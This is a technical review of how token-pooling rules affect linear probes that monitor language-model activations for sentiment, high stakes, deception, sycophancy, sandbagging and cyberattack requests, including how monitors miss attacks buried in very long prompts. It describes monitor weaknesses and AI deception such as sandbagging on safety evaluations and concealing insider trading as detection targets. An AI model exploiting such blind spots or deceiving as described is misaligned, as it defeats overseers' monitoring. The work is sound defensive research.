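The results for individual concepts make more sense if one asks which tokens carry the evidence. PoolBench includes rules that average only the last few tokens, so its results show what happens as the pool grows from the end of the passage towards the beginning:

| Tokens averaged (Llama-3.1-8B) | Film-review sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.934 | 0.834 |
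| Last 4 | 0.911 | 0.846 |
| Last 8 | 0.894 | 0.846 |
| Last 16 | 0.893 | 0.854 |
| All | 0.878 | 0.905 |

For sentiment, the score falls each time the pool grows. By the end of a review, the model has processed all the praise and criticism and can combine them into an overall judgement, whereas many earlier tokens are plot summary or remarks that the reviewer later qualifies. For toxicity, the score rises as the pool grows. An insult can appear anywhere in a comment, and the model won't necessarily carry it forward to the last token. The comments are also short, so one offensive phrase makes up a larger share of the average.

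Numerical precision is the only concept in the earlier table for which the max works best. Its positive passages are research abstracts, and its negative ones are news passages with no digits. A single number is therefore enough to identify the class, and the max preserves a strong response to it that a mean would dilute. The max still does badly on toxicity, where one word may also be decisive, possibly because taking the max per dimension also preserves extreme values from the harmless words.

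EleutherAI found a similar reversal between two collections of datasets, using two small models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. The first collection, MOSAIC, has 11 datasets on subjects such as news topics, customers' banking questions and jailbreak prompts. The second, Neurons-In-A-Haystack, comes from earlier research into what individual neurons represent. EleutherAI trained the probes on 80% of each dataset and tested them on the rest. Mean probes were generally more accurate on MOSAIC, and last-token probes were generally more accurate on Neurons-In-A-Haystack. Words throughout a news article indicate its topic, which suits mean probes. EleutherAI does not explain why last-token probes did better on the second collection. The relevant words may tend to come near the end of those texts, but nobody has tested this.

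The prompt can also move evidence to the last token. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) classified sentences from financial texts by whether they concern environmental, social or governance matters. It used 2,000 labelled sentences per topic and four models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Each sentence appeared inside a fixed prompt that directed the model's attention to the topic. The study trained a separate linear probe on nearly every layer and combined the results with a second classifier. For environmental matters, the best probe used the last token and reached an accuracy of 0.951. For social and governance matters, the best probes used max pooling and reached 0.922 and 0.864.

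The best rule may not really have changed, because each of these winners is the best of twelve combinations of model and pooling rule, and the confidence intervals extend 0.010 to 0.016 on either side, so a small lead could be due to chance. The max is probably taken per dimension, as in PoolBench, since the probes take one pooled vector per layer. It did well here on single sentences but badly in PoolBench on passages of several hundred tokens, perhaps because shorter texts have fewer irrelevant tokens with extreme values.

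Hazenoot and colleagues also built artificial paragraphs with varying numbers of sentences about a topic. The mean-pooled probe score tracked this number better than the score from their other method, which extracts concept directions with a non-linear model. This is to be expected, because the average rises with the share of relevant tokens, whereas the max may barely change after the first relevant sentence. That difference is a reason to use the mean when measuring how much of a text concerns a topic, but not when only checking whether the topic comes up.

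A direction learned at one position may not work at others. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted directions for truthfulness and sentiment to the last token's activations in three models from different families. The truthfulness data were true and false answers to questions, and the sentiment data were 2,000 Yelp reviews. They compared scoring the last token with taking the highest score over all tokens. Scoring the last token separated the classes better for both concepts in all three models, by up to 0.10 AUROC.

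This max uses token scores, unlike PoolBench's. The comparison puts it at a disadvantage, though, because the pooling rule changed between fitting and testing. A token halfway through a false answer may also look much like one in a true answer, because the word that makes the answer false has not yet appeared. A probe trained with the max could do better.

### Do learned weights remove the need to choose?

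An attention probe can learn to favour the end of the text, spread its weight evenly or pick out particular words, so in principle it should match whichever simple rule suits the dataset. In EleutherAI's results, it comes close to doing so only with several heads. On MOSAIC, a probe with eight heads was mostly more accurate than mean pooling, while one with a single head had mixed results. Going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight. The probes used different optimisers, which affects the size of these gaps.

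On Neurons-In-A-Haystack, an attention probe with even one head beat mean pooling. Eight heads were not clearly better than a last-token probe, however, and the results varied a lot between datasets. An attention probe can act as a last-token probe, but it has to learn to do so from a limited number of examples.

EleutherAI also measured how evenly the probes spread their attention over the tokens. Attention was generally more even in probes with more heads, although this depended strongly on the dataset. Single-head probes sometimes concentrated on words relevant to the task, such as words related to gender in a set of short biographies. These attention patterns show which tokens a probe uses, but not whether the same words would remain reliable evidence in other texts.

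Kramár and colleagues, whose MultiMax probe is meant for long inputs, also tested their designs on academic datasets with Gemma-2 9B. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the attention probe scored 0.9834, a design produced by an automated search scored 0.9833, and MultiMax scored 0.979. MultiMax scored about 0.004 lower than the attention probe, which makes its shortfall from a perfect score about a quarter larger. This loss is small enough to accept if MultiMax prevents large failures on long inputs, but there is no reason to prefer it based on these results alone.

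### Covariance pooling

Covariance pooling records which features occur together in the same token, whereas the earlier rules summarise individual features or scores. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) uses it alongside mean and attention pooling to predict whether a language model's forecast of a real-world event is correct. The probes take activations from the model's written reasoning.

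A covariance probe learns two sets of k directions, l₁ to l_k and r₁ to r_k. For each pair of directions, it calculates

C_ij = (1/n) Σ_t (l_i·x_t)(r_j·x_t)

and a linear classifier then scores the k × k numbers. A small example shows what this adds. Suppose each token has two features, and a text has two tokens. In text A, one token has both features, (1, 1), and the other has neither, (0, 0). In text B, one token has only the first feature, (1, 0), and the other has only the second, (0, 1). The mean is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so a linear probe with mean pooling can't tell the texts apart. The average product of the two features is 0.5 in text A and 0 in text B.

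The final score can also be written as an average of token scores, each of which depends on products of the activation's entries rather than on a weighted sum of them. Covariance pooling is therefore mean pooling with a more flexible token score. It can detect combinations that a linear score misses, but a short piece of evidence in a long text still gets only a small share of the average. It also has more weights to learn. With activations of 4,096 entries and k = 8, the two sets of directions alone contain 65,536 weights, compared with 4,096 for a linear probe with mean pooling.

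Sarfati and colleagues report that probes on pooled activations gave much better calibrated estimates than the confidence the model stated in words. A well-calibrated estimate of 70% is right about 70% of the time. This supports using activations to judge a forecast, but it does not show that covariance pooling works better than the plain mean, because the comparison is with the model's stated confidence.

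## Does the pooling rule affect transfer to new kinds of text?

Pooling rules that score almost the same on text like the training data can differ by more than 0.1 AUROC on text from another source. Last-token pooling usually loses the most AUROC, while the mean and the weighted averages tend to score similarly. McKenzie and colleagues made the broadest comparison, training probes on about 8,000 artificial messages and testing them on six existing datasets.

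### Six pooling rules on six outside datasets

To make the training texts, GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations, one with high stakes and one with low stakes, and then a message to fit each. The messages are in four languages and run from about 20 to 200 words. A classifier that only counted words labelled 88.9% of them correctly, and McKenzie and colleagues removed the messages with the most revealing words. The test datasets look quite different:

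| Test dataset | Content | Test texts | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Chatbot conversations, many with harmful requests | 2,984 | 276 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts written to elicit harmful answers | 1,513 | 23 |
| ToolACE | Artificial conversations involving software tools | 734 | 804 |
| MT Samples | Doctors' reports | 604 | 785 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 170 |
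| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 328 |

The artificial texts average 99 tokens, so most of these datasets also differ from them in length. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test texts, and half the texts in each test set are high-stakes.

The six rules were the last token, the mean, the max, softmax, attention and the rolling mean. Each probe used the same rule in training and testing. Attention, softmax and the mean did best, with small gaps between them. The attention probe averaged 0.916 over the six datasets, compared with more than 0.99 on held-out artificial messages. The last token did badly throughout. The max and the rolling mean were also weaker overall, but on MTS Dialog they nearly matched the top three.

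McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a few specific words may determine the stakes in MTS Dialog, which would suit max pooling. The dataset provides little evidence about this because it has only 43 texts per class, which gives an AUROC of 0.9 a standard error of about 0.035. The study's error bars come from three training runs with different random seeds, so they don't include this uncertainty. McKenzie and colleagues also don't mention a similar result for MT Samples, the other medical dataset.

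They blame missing context for the general weakness of the max and the rolling mean, as they do for the last token. Training could also contribute, since a max probe learns from only one token per text at each step. A separate problem with the rolling mean is that it works very differently on short and long texts. More than a third of the training messages have only about 20 words, so its 40-token window covers most or all of each one and it behaves like the mean. In a ToolACE conversation of 804 tokens, it picks the highest of 765 windows.

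The order of the leading pooling rules also differed between the development and test data. Attention had the highest average on the development data, which McKenzie and colleagues used for design choices, so they adopted it for their later experiments. Softmax scored slightly higher on the test data. This reversal may come partly from the change of datasets and not only from chance, because only four of the six datasets have a development part. Softmax beat a small fine-tuned language model on Mental Health, one of the two datasets without a development part, and attention did not, so softmax must have scored higher than attention there.

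The ranking of the pooling rules also depended on the amount of training data. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on sets of different sizes and found that the mean did best on the smaller ones, while attention and softmax needed more examples to overtake it. The number of weights can't fully explain this, because softmax and mean probes have the same number. A more likely reason is that a softmax probe weights tokens by its own scores. Those scores are poor early in training, so the probe may learn from the wrong tokens, whereas a mean probe weights all tokens equally.

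A few labelled texts from the new source helped more than switching between the leading rules. In a shorter account of the project, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that 32 such texts raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97.

Without that extra data, the best probe's catch rate was only 43% at a 1% false positive rate, and it was low on every dataset except MT Samples. Some of the errors would probably remain under any pooling rule. In Mental Health, the probes wrongly flagged very short messages such as "What's the schedule?", which have few tokens to pool. In ToolACE, they missed cases where the stakes depend on who is using the model, such as a routine stock price request from a trading firm.

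Other errors do look like pooling errors. The attention probe gave a lower score to a request for instructions on harassing people when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona. A rule that keeps the highest score might have done better on that prompt.

### Gaps that held-out text does not reveal

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compares three pooling rules on both familiar and new text, using Llama-3.1-8B. The probes detect deception, high stakes and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. These are the AUROCs for its logistic-regression probes:

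| Behaviour | Test texts | Last token | Mean | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Held-out | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Deception | AI Liar | 0.818 | 0.974 | 0.989 |
| Deception | Roleplaying | 0.554 | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| High stakes | Held-out | 0.968 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| High stakes | Anthropic HH-RLHF | 0.686 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
| Sycophancy | Held-out | 0.975 | 0.970 | 0.974 |
| Sycophancy | Arithmetic | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.861 |

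The three pooling rules differ by at most 0.03 on held-out text, but the best and worst differ by more than 0.15 on AI Liar and Roleplaying. A researcher with only the held-out deception results would have almost no reason to prefer the mean to the last token.

The two deception tests differ in how closely they resemble the training data. In training, both classes used the same true statements as the model's responses, cut off five words before the end, and differed only in whether the system prompt told the model to be honest or deceptive. Similarly, AI Liar puts the same prewritten answer, such as one about a T-shirt, after one prompt that makes it true and another that makes it a lie. Every probe did much worse on Roleplaying, where the honest and deceptive answers are worded differently.

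Attention pooling did better than mean pooling on AI Liar but worse on Roleplaying. Length may explain the Roleplaying result. The training statements had a median of six scored tokens, while the two Roleplaying answers printed in the study have more than 80 each. An attention probe that has only learned to weight about six tokens may weight the tokens in a long answer badly. Mean pooling avoids this problem because it weights all tokens equally, but it can still dilute the evidence.

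Sycophancy reverses the order because of how the data were built. The replies follow a template, and a sycophantic reply usually differs from a candid one only in its final answer word. The arithmetic test keeps this template and changes the subject. Mean pooling gives each of the identical words as much weight as the answer, whereas last-token pooling uses the token just after the answer. The attention probe can learn which tokens to weight most, and in one example it gave the answer word 38% of the weight.

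The probes in these comparisons differed in more than their pooling rule. The last-token and mean probes used rescaled activations and a strong L2 penalty, while the attention probe used a different optimiser with a weak penalty and averaged three training runs. The study also chose each layer by how well a mean-pooled probe performed on it. On Roleplaying, the 95% confidence intervals for the mean (0.67 to 0.74) and attention (0.62 to 0.69) probes overlap slightly. On Anthropic HH-RLHF, the order reverses at a 1% false positive rate, where the attention probe caught 7.3% of high-stakes conversations and the mean probe caught 5.1%.

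Transfer also depends on how the direction is fitted. When the study replaced logistic regression with the difference between the two classes' average activations, last-token pooling scored 0.669 on Roleplaying and mean pooling scored 0.654. The near-chance result for last-token pooling in the table is therefore due to its combination with logistic regression, not to pooling alone.

McKenzie and colleagues' probes did far better on Anthropic HH-RLHF, with an AUROC of 0.95. *Probing and Steering* suggests their larger model could explain the difference. But McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe for the same 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.887 over all six datasets, only 0.029 below their probe for the 70-billion-parameter model. Other differences probably contribute, such as the smaller training set of about 3,000 texts and the choice of layer.

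### Which part of a deceptive response should a probe average?

The deception design in that study comes from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B on two datasets, one with instructions to be honest or deceptive and one with simple role-playing scenarios. Their probe averages token scores over the model's response only. Leaving out the prompt matters when the instruction contains a word such as "deceptive", because a probe could otherwise get a perfect score by detecting that word. However, the activations of the response tokens can still carry information about the instruction.

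Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested whether the probes still worked on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. These rates are not comparable with McKenzie and colleagues' 43%, because ordinary chats differ from the deceptive responses in topic and format as well as in honesty. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider current performance insufficient for a robust defence.

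Their results show that averaging over a response can transfer well. The choice of tokens can also change the conclusion, but the evidence for this is a single experiment that a researcher posted on an online forum in 2026, without peer review. The researcher trained probes for Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model, on the role-playing data and tested them on 912 responses to multiple-choice questions. Some of these responses showed sandbagging, meaning that the model had deliberately answered badly.

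One probe averaged the activations over the whole response, and another averaged only the last four tokens. The researcher tested both on the original responses, which included reasoning, and on copies that replaced each response with a fixed sentence stating the selected answer:

| Tokens averaged | Original responses | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
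| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

An AUROC of 0.221 means that the probe ranked the honest response above the deceptive one in 78% of pairs. A researcher who tested only whole-response averaging would conclude that the direction learned from role-playing is reversed for sandbagging, and that a uniform format partly corrects the reversal. Testing only the last four tokens would instead lead them to conclude that the direction works slightly better than chance, and that a uniform format makes it worse.

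The difference between the two changes was 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The researcher had chosen the four-token window on another Llama model and fixed the analysis before running this test, which makes a lucky choice of window less likely. After a later correction to the training data, the difference was 0.395. The interval only accounts for uncertainty from the choice of test texts, and retraining the probes on other examples could give different values.

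It is also unclear what the probes were detecting. The fixed sentence removes the reasoning that justified the deceptive label, so the new text may not be deceptive. A score based only on which dataset each question came from reached an AUROC of 0.946, so a probe that responds to a question's subject could produce a strong ranking in either direction. In an earlier test on Gemma-2-9B, the fixed sentence barely changed the whole-response result. Neither probe was a useful detector, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the last four tokens in general. It suggests that a transfer result for deception is hard to interpret unless researchers state exactly which tokens they averaged.

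### Probes carried between models

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tested pooling under a different kind of shift, training a probe on one model and using it on another without retraining. A normal probe can't do this, because the same activation entry has no shared meaning in two independently trained models, and the activations may differ in length.

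Their method compares each activation with those of a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. For an activation u and an anchor's activation v, it calculates the angle between them:

s(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

With 600 anchors, each token gets a list of 600 angles. The 17th angle is always measured from the 17th anchor, whichever model produced the activations, so probe weights trained on one model can be applied to another. Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers before calculating the angles, so they don't have to match layers between models.

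For the pooling test, the probes predicted whether Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, would label a model's response unsafe. The experiment used six models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters and 600 training prompts from each of two collections, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. When Bakker and Louizos averaged the angles over the response tokens, a linear probe scored 0.946 on BeaverTails in the model it was trained on and an average of 0.750 in other models.

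An attention probe with a single head did consistently worse than this mean-pooled probe, both within one model and between models. Bakker and Louizos describe the gaps as large but give no figures. They suggest that unsafe responses are too rare for the probe to learn which tokens to weight most heavily. If 5% of 600 responses were unsafe, for example, it would have only 30 unsafe examples to learn from. A mean-pooled probe would have to learn a direction from the same 30 examples, but it wouldn't also have to learn how to weight the tokens.

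To test this explanation, they gave the rarer class more weight in the loss. This improved the attention probe substantially, but it still did worse than the mean-pooled probe. The reweighting did not help the mean-pooled probe overall, and in other models it lowered that probe's AUROC by 0.021 on BeaverTails and 0.009 on Toxic-chat. Penalising the attention probe's weights more strongly improved it only slightly further. On BeaverTails, the remaining gap was mainly on long responses, where the attention probe has more tokens to choose from.

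Rare positives are probably only part of the explanation. When Bakker and Louizos trained attention probes on ordinary activations instead of angles, the results within one model were close to those of mean pooling. Unsafe responses are just as rare in that setting, so something about combining attention with angles must also matter, though Bakker and Louizos don't settle on a cause.

### Does learned pooling transfer worse than fixed pooling?

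The evidence doesn't support a general rule that learned weights transfer worse. These are the comparisons between attention and the mean on new texts or new models, ordered by the size of the training set:

| New data | Training texts | Attention compared with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Six outside datasets, high stakes, 70B model | About 8,000 | Slightly better |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF, high stakes, 8B model | About 3,000 | 0.019 worse |
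| Arithmetic, sycophancy | About 2,700 | 0.036 better |
| Other models, unsafe responses, angles to anchors | 600 | Worse |
| AI Liar, deception | About 490 | 0.015 better |
| Roleplaying, deception | About 490 | 0.049 worse |

Training set size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because attention won on AI Liar with very few examples. AI Liar and the arithmetic test both keep the format of their training data, so the probe's learned weights still pick out useful tokens. Where the format changed, attention beat the mean only in McKenzie and colleagues' study, which had by far the most training data. It's plausible that learned weights need either a familiar format or many varied examples. But an explanation with two conditions can easily fit six results, and these studies also differ in their models, layers and optimisers.

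The evidence for the role of training data is more direct, because McKenzie and colleagues varied the number of examples while keeping the test datasets the same. Their softmax probe also needed more data than the mean probe, even though it has no separate attention weights to learn. The need for more data may therefore apply to any pooling rule whose weights depend on the activations, not just attention.

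Nobody has tested the role of format as directly. A researcher could train mean and attention probes on the same texts, then test them after moving the relevant sentence or changing the template around it, without changing its content. If performance fell more for the attention probe, the learned weights would be the cause. If it fell equally for both, the problem would more likely be the direction that the probe uses to score tokens, which no pooling rule can correct.

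## What happens when inputs are far longer than the training texts?

Language models now accept prompts of around a million tokens. Most of the evidence on how probes perform at that length comes from Kramár and colleagues, who trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A probe that averages over the whole prompt misses nearly every such request, while one that uses the highest token scores flags many harmless prompts. Averaging over short windows largely avoids both problems.

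### The design of the Gemini study

The training set had 3,175 prompts: 1,928 short attacks (fewer than 10,000 tokens), 1,206 ordinary harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. Neither the training data nor the validation data included long prompts.

Kramár and colleagues made long harmless prompts by taking coding requests from user traffic and adding related code repositories until each prompt was close to Gemini's limit of about 1,040,000 tokens. The requests came from their short harmless test set, so the long prompts differ from the short ones mainly in the added code. They made the long attacks in a similar way, but from harmful requests that were not in the short test.

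They chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted error on validation data. The weights are 50 for a false alarm on an ordinary prompt, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless prompt about cybersecurity. The validation data contain only ordinary prompts and short attacks, so only the first two weights affect the threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the weighted error if it adds fewer than ten percentage points of missed attacks for each point of false alarms it removes.

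The same weights produce an overall test error from nine test sets. The published scores match this calculation:

error = (50F + 5M + 2H)/57

F is the average false positive rate on two sets of ordinary prompts, one short and one long. M is the average false negative rate on five sets of attacks, and H is the average false positive rate on two sets of harmless cybersecurity prompts. Because F averages fewer sets than M, one percentage point of false positives on long prompts counts as much as 25 points of missed long attacks.

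### Results on long prompts

Here are the error rates on short and long prompts, with the same threshold for both lengths:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
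| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Trained with attention, tested with MultiMax | 8.35% | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% | 21.93% |
| Rolling-mean attention | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Trained with rolling-mean attention, tested with MultiMax | 8.12% | 1.73% | 0.5% | 1.85% | 2.50% |

As inputs get longer, the mean and attention probes flag fewer attacks and fewer harmless prompts. The moving-average and MultiMax probes catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms. The rolling-mean attention probe changes the least.

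The weighted error hides much of this. The attention probe misses 88% of long attacks and MultiMax misses 0.4%, yet the attention probe has the lower overall error. False alarms on long harmless prompts account for 3.4 of the 5.35 points in MultiMax's error, while missed long attacks add only 1.5 points to the attention probe's. An operator concerned mainly with attacks hidden in long prompts would prefer MultiMax.

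Small differences in the long-attack column mean little. The percentages are all multiples of 1/231, so the gap between 1.73% and 3.03% is probably three prompts. The attention, MultiMax and rolling-mean probes are also not fully linear, so comparing them with the linear probes doesn't isolate the effect of the pooling rule.

Kramár and colleagues also prompted three Gemini models to classify the same texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06% of the long attacks, Pro missed 13.42%, and the smaller Flash-Lite missed 55.41%. All three raised false alarms on less than 1% of long harmless prompts. Some full language models therefore also perform poorly on long inputs. The rolling-mean attention probe missed fewer long attacks than any of the three but raised slightly more false alarms.

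### Why whole-prompt averages miss long attacks

An attention probe can process a long prompt one token at a time without storing the earlier activations. Kramár and colleagues derive the rule for updating its running average A when token n arrives with value v_n and attention score s_n:

A_n = A_{n−1} + β_n (v_n − A_{n−1}), where β_n = exp(s_n) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_n))

This update rule is meant to save memory, but it also shows how dilution works. Each update moves the average a fraction β_n of the way to the new value. For the plain mean, β_n is 1/n, so the millionth token moves the average only a millionth of the way. An exponential moving average (EMA) has a fixed β, which is 0.5 in this study, so each token moves the average halfway to its own value, whether it comes early or late in a long prompt.

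Attention can resist dilution only if the attack's tokens have much higher attention scores than the rest. Suppose every harmless token has a score of 0 and the attack consists of 20 tokens that all share one higher score. To get half the total weight, the attack tokens each need a score of 1.4 in a 100-token prompt and 10.8 in a million-token prompt. Training on short prompts does little to make the probe learn such a large gap.

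In the paper's results, the attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed most of the attacks. The paper introduces MultiMax by describing the opposite problem, that attention causes too many false alarms on long inputs.

Dilution may also help explain why Bakker and Louizos' attention probe had trouble with long responses, even in the model they trained it on.

### Why maxima raise false alarms

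The mean and EMA probes in the Gemini study are both linear probes trained with mean pooling, and they differ only in the rule used at test time. Replacing the mean with the highest moving average cut the share of long attacks missed from 99% to 2%, but raised the false alarm rate from 0.5% to 13.6%. Under the moving-average rule, a few high-scoring tokens anywhere in a huge code repository can trigger an alarm, and training with mean pooling does little to prevent such tokens.

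The EMA probe also produces many false positives on texts much shorter than a million tokens. It flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, while the mean probe flagged 8%. These conversations contain many words that also occur in attacks, and one short run of such words is enough for the EMA probe to flag a conversation.

Training a probe with attention and testing it with MultiMax creates the same mismatch in a more extreme form. This probe caught every long attack but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. Using MultiMax in training as well reduced this to 7.8%, because training then directly lowers the highest scores in harmless texts. But it can only lower scores for the kinds of tokens that occur in short prompts, and a million tokens of code will include many other kinds.

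Adding heads appears to make the problem worse. MultiMax with 20 heads flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. A MultiMax score is the sum of the highest token score from each head, and each of these highest scores tends to rise with length. If token scores were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the highest of 100 would average about 2.5 and the highest of a million about 4.9. Going from 100 tokens to a million would then raise the total by about 24 with ten heads and about 48 with 20, even if no head had detected anything suspicious. This is only a possible explanation, because real heads overlap and training can rescale them. MultiMax results also vary a lot between training runs.

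The low miss rates of these probes partly reflect their false alarms. If the surrounding code alone triggers an alarm in 44% of harmless prompts, it will probably do so in many attack prompts too, whether or not the probe responds to the attack itself. This may help explain why MultiMax missed 15% of short attacks but almost no long ones. The added code raises the score, so the harmful request has to add less to reach the threshold.

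Rolling-mean attention limits both effects. Its ten-token window fits inside even a brief request, and a stray token usually gets only part of the window's weight, although attention can still concentrate on a single token. With 20 heads, this probe missed 5.2% of long attacks and flagged 1.0% of long harmless prompts, without MultiMax's sharp rise in false alarms.

Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling-mean attention probe for their further experiments. Testing it with MultiMax instead gave a slightly lower weighted error, but the results varied much more between training runs. A probe produced by automated search performed similarly on long prompts, though the search had used long prompts for feedback.

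### Is the threshold to blame?

A probe with many false alarms may rank long prompts well and simply need a higher threshold, as in the earlier worked example. An appendix to the Gemini study provides some evidence. It repeats the evaluation with a weight of 1 instead of 5 for missed attacks, which leads to much stricter thresholds:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
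|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 29.9% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Attention | 19.5% | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 18.1% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| MultiMax | 16.7% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Trained with attention, tested with MultiMax | 24.1% | 2.2% | 3.8% |
| Rolling-mean attention | 16.7% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| Trained with rolling-mean attention, tested with MultiMax | 20.7% | 4.8% | 0.5% |

The probe trained with attention and tested with MultiMax now flags 3.8% of long harmless prompts instead of 44%, and still catches nearly 98% of long attacks. Most of its false alarms therefore seem to have come from a threshold that was too low for long prompts, although the new weights may also have led the researchers to select a different training run. With the stricter threshold, the probe misses 24% of short attacks, up from 8%.

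An operator could avoid this conflict by setting separate thresholds for short and long prompts, but Kramár and colleagues don't report results for this. Their results also don't show whether a lower threshold for long prompts would make the mean and attention probes effective. Both raise few or no false alarms on long prompts, so the operator can afford to lower it. But if the attack barely changes the average, a lower threshold would flag harmless prompts about as often as attacks.

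Thresholds can fail for reasons other than length. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that a threshold set on one dataset didn't work on another, and recommends recalibrating such a probe on the deployer's own data. If the probe will monitor long prompts, that data should include long harmless prompts, which are much easier to collect than long attacks.

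### Training on long prompts

An attention probe trained on both long and short prompts missed 1.34% of long attacks, compared with 87.88% when trained only on short ones. It flagged 1.17% of long harmless prompts. Its weighted error was 2.38%, slightly below the 2.64% of the selected rolling-mean probe. Attention pooling can therefore handle long prompts, and the earlier failure came from what the probe had learned on short ones.

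This result isn't quite comparable with the others, because the probe's training data included long prompts. Kramár and colleagues may also have tested it on different prompts, since its percentages don't fit the same numbers of test prompts as the other probes' results.

Training with long prompts cost 22 times as much as with short ones, mainly because of the volume of data. Google doesn't disclose the size of Gemini's activations, but if each had 8,192 two-byte entries, those for one million-token prompt would take up about 16 gigabytes. The full set didn't fit in the accelerators' memory, so the researchers built a system that continually loaded new batches while keeping the mix of short and long prompts steady.

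The 22-fold increase matters most to researchers comparing many designs, as in the same study's automated search, which trained and evaluated about 2,500 probes. A company that has already chosen a design might gladly accept the increase for one final probe, since the starting figure is small. No published result shows whether training the rolling-mean probe on long prompts would improve it further.

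### Does length itself change the activations?

Dilution describes the effect of length when each token's score stays the same. But the activations themselves may change with length, and no pooling rule is designed to correct that. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) studied a detector that compares a text's last-token activation with those of stored, labelled examples. It uses the same activations as a last-token probe, although it isn't a linear probe.

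On two small models, the detector's average AUROC for harmful content fell from 0.742 on texts of up to 256 tokens to 0.554 on texts of more than 1,000. For answers that contradict a source document, it fell from 0.994 to 0.556. Ronchetti attributes the decline partly to drift in the activations as texts get longer, and partly to how hard it is to compress a long document into one final vector. When the stored examples matched the test texts in length, AUROC on the second task was 0.853 for medium-length texts but only 0.607 above 1,000 tokens. The recovery at medium length suggests that drift is real, but correcting for it does not seem to be enough on the longest texts. Using only the last token is therefore not a safe way to avoid dilution.

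The Gemini study can't separate dilution from drift, because adding code both lengthens the prompt and reduces the attack's share of it. *LongGuard* (2026) describes a test for text-based safety classifiers that could separate them, and it would work for probes too. One set of prompts surrounds a harmful sample with neutral text. A control set repeats the harmful sample until it fills the same length, so nothing dilutes it. If a mean probe failed on the first set but not on the control, dilution would be the main cause. Failure on both would point to drift in the activations.

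Longer texts don't always contain a smaller share of evidence. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested detectors of false statements on answers that three language models wrote under limits of 256 and 1,024 tokens:

| Model size | Average answer length, in tokens | AUROC, mean | AUROC, max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 188 | 0.768 | 0.781 |
| 8 billion parameters | 391 | 0.851 | 0.861 |
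| 12 billion parameters | 237 | 0.669 | 0.750 |
| 12 billion parameters | 922 | 0.728 | 0.849 |
| 70 billion parameters | 241 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| 70 billion parameters | 983 | 0.742 | 0.788 |

Mean pooling did better on longer answers than on shorter ones for two of the three models. A long answer can contain many false statements, so its evidence may grow with its length, whereas a request buried in code stays the same size as the code gets longer. Max pooling still beat mean pooling in every case. Its lead grew for the two larger models, whose answers became about four times longer, but barely changed for the smallest model, whose answers only doubled in length. The longer answers also differ in content, so length may not be the only cause. The paper contrasts its max pooling with methods that combine token scores, which suggests that it takes the maximum of each feature across tokens.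 Its results may not carry over to a probe that takes the highest token score.

### The original test of the moving-average probe

Cunningham and colleagues, who introduced the EMA probe at Anthropic in 2025, tested it under very different conditions from the Gemini study. They trained their probes on about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about biological weapons. The harmful test data included about 4,000 prompts generated from a fixed set of questions and 2,500 from people Anthropic invited to try to bypass its safeguards.

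Their main measure was the area under the curve for false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, plotted on a logarithmic scale so that low rates count for more. On this measure, the EMA probe fell between two dedicated classifiers that used about 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model. The mean probe did worse than a classifier that used 0.6%. Cunningham and colleagues designed the EMA probe for long inputs, but they don't break the results down by length. The EMA probe did much better than the mean probe on a mixed set of jailbreaks, but the results don't show how either probe's performance changes as prompts get longer.

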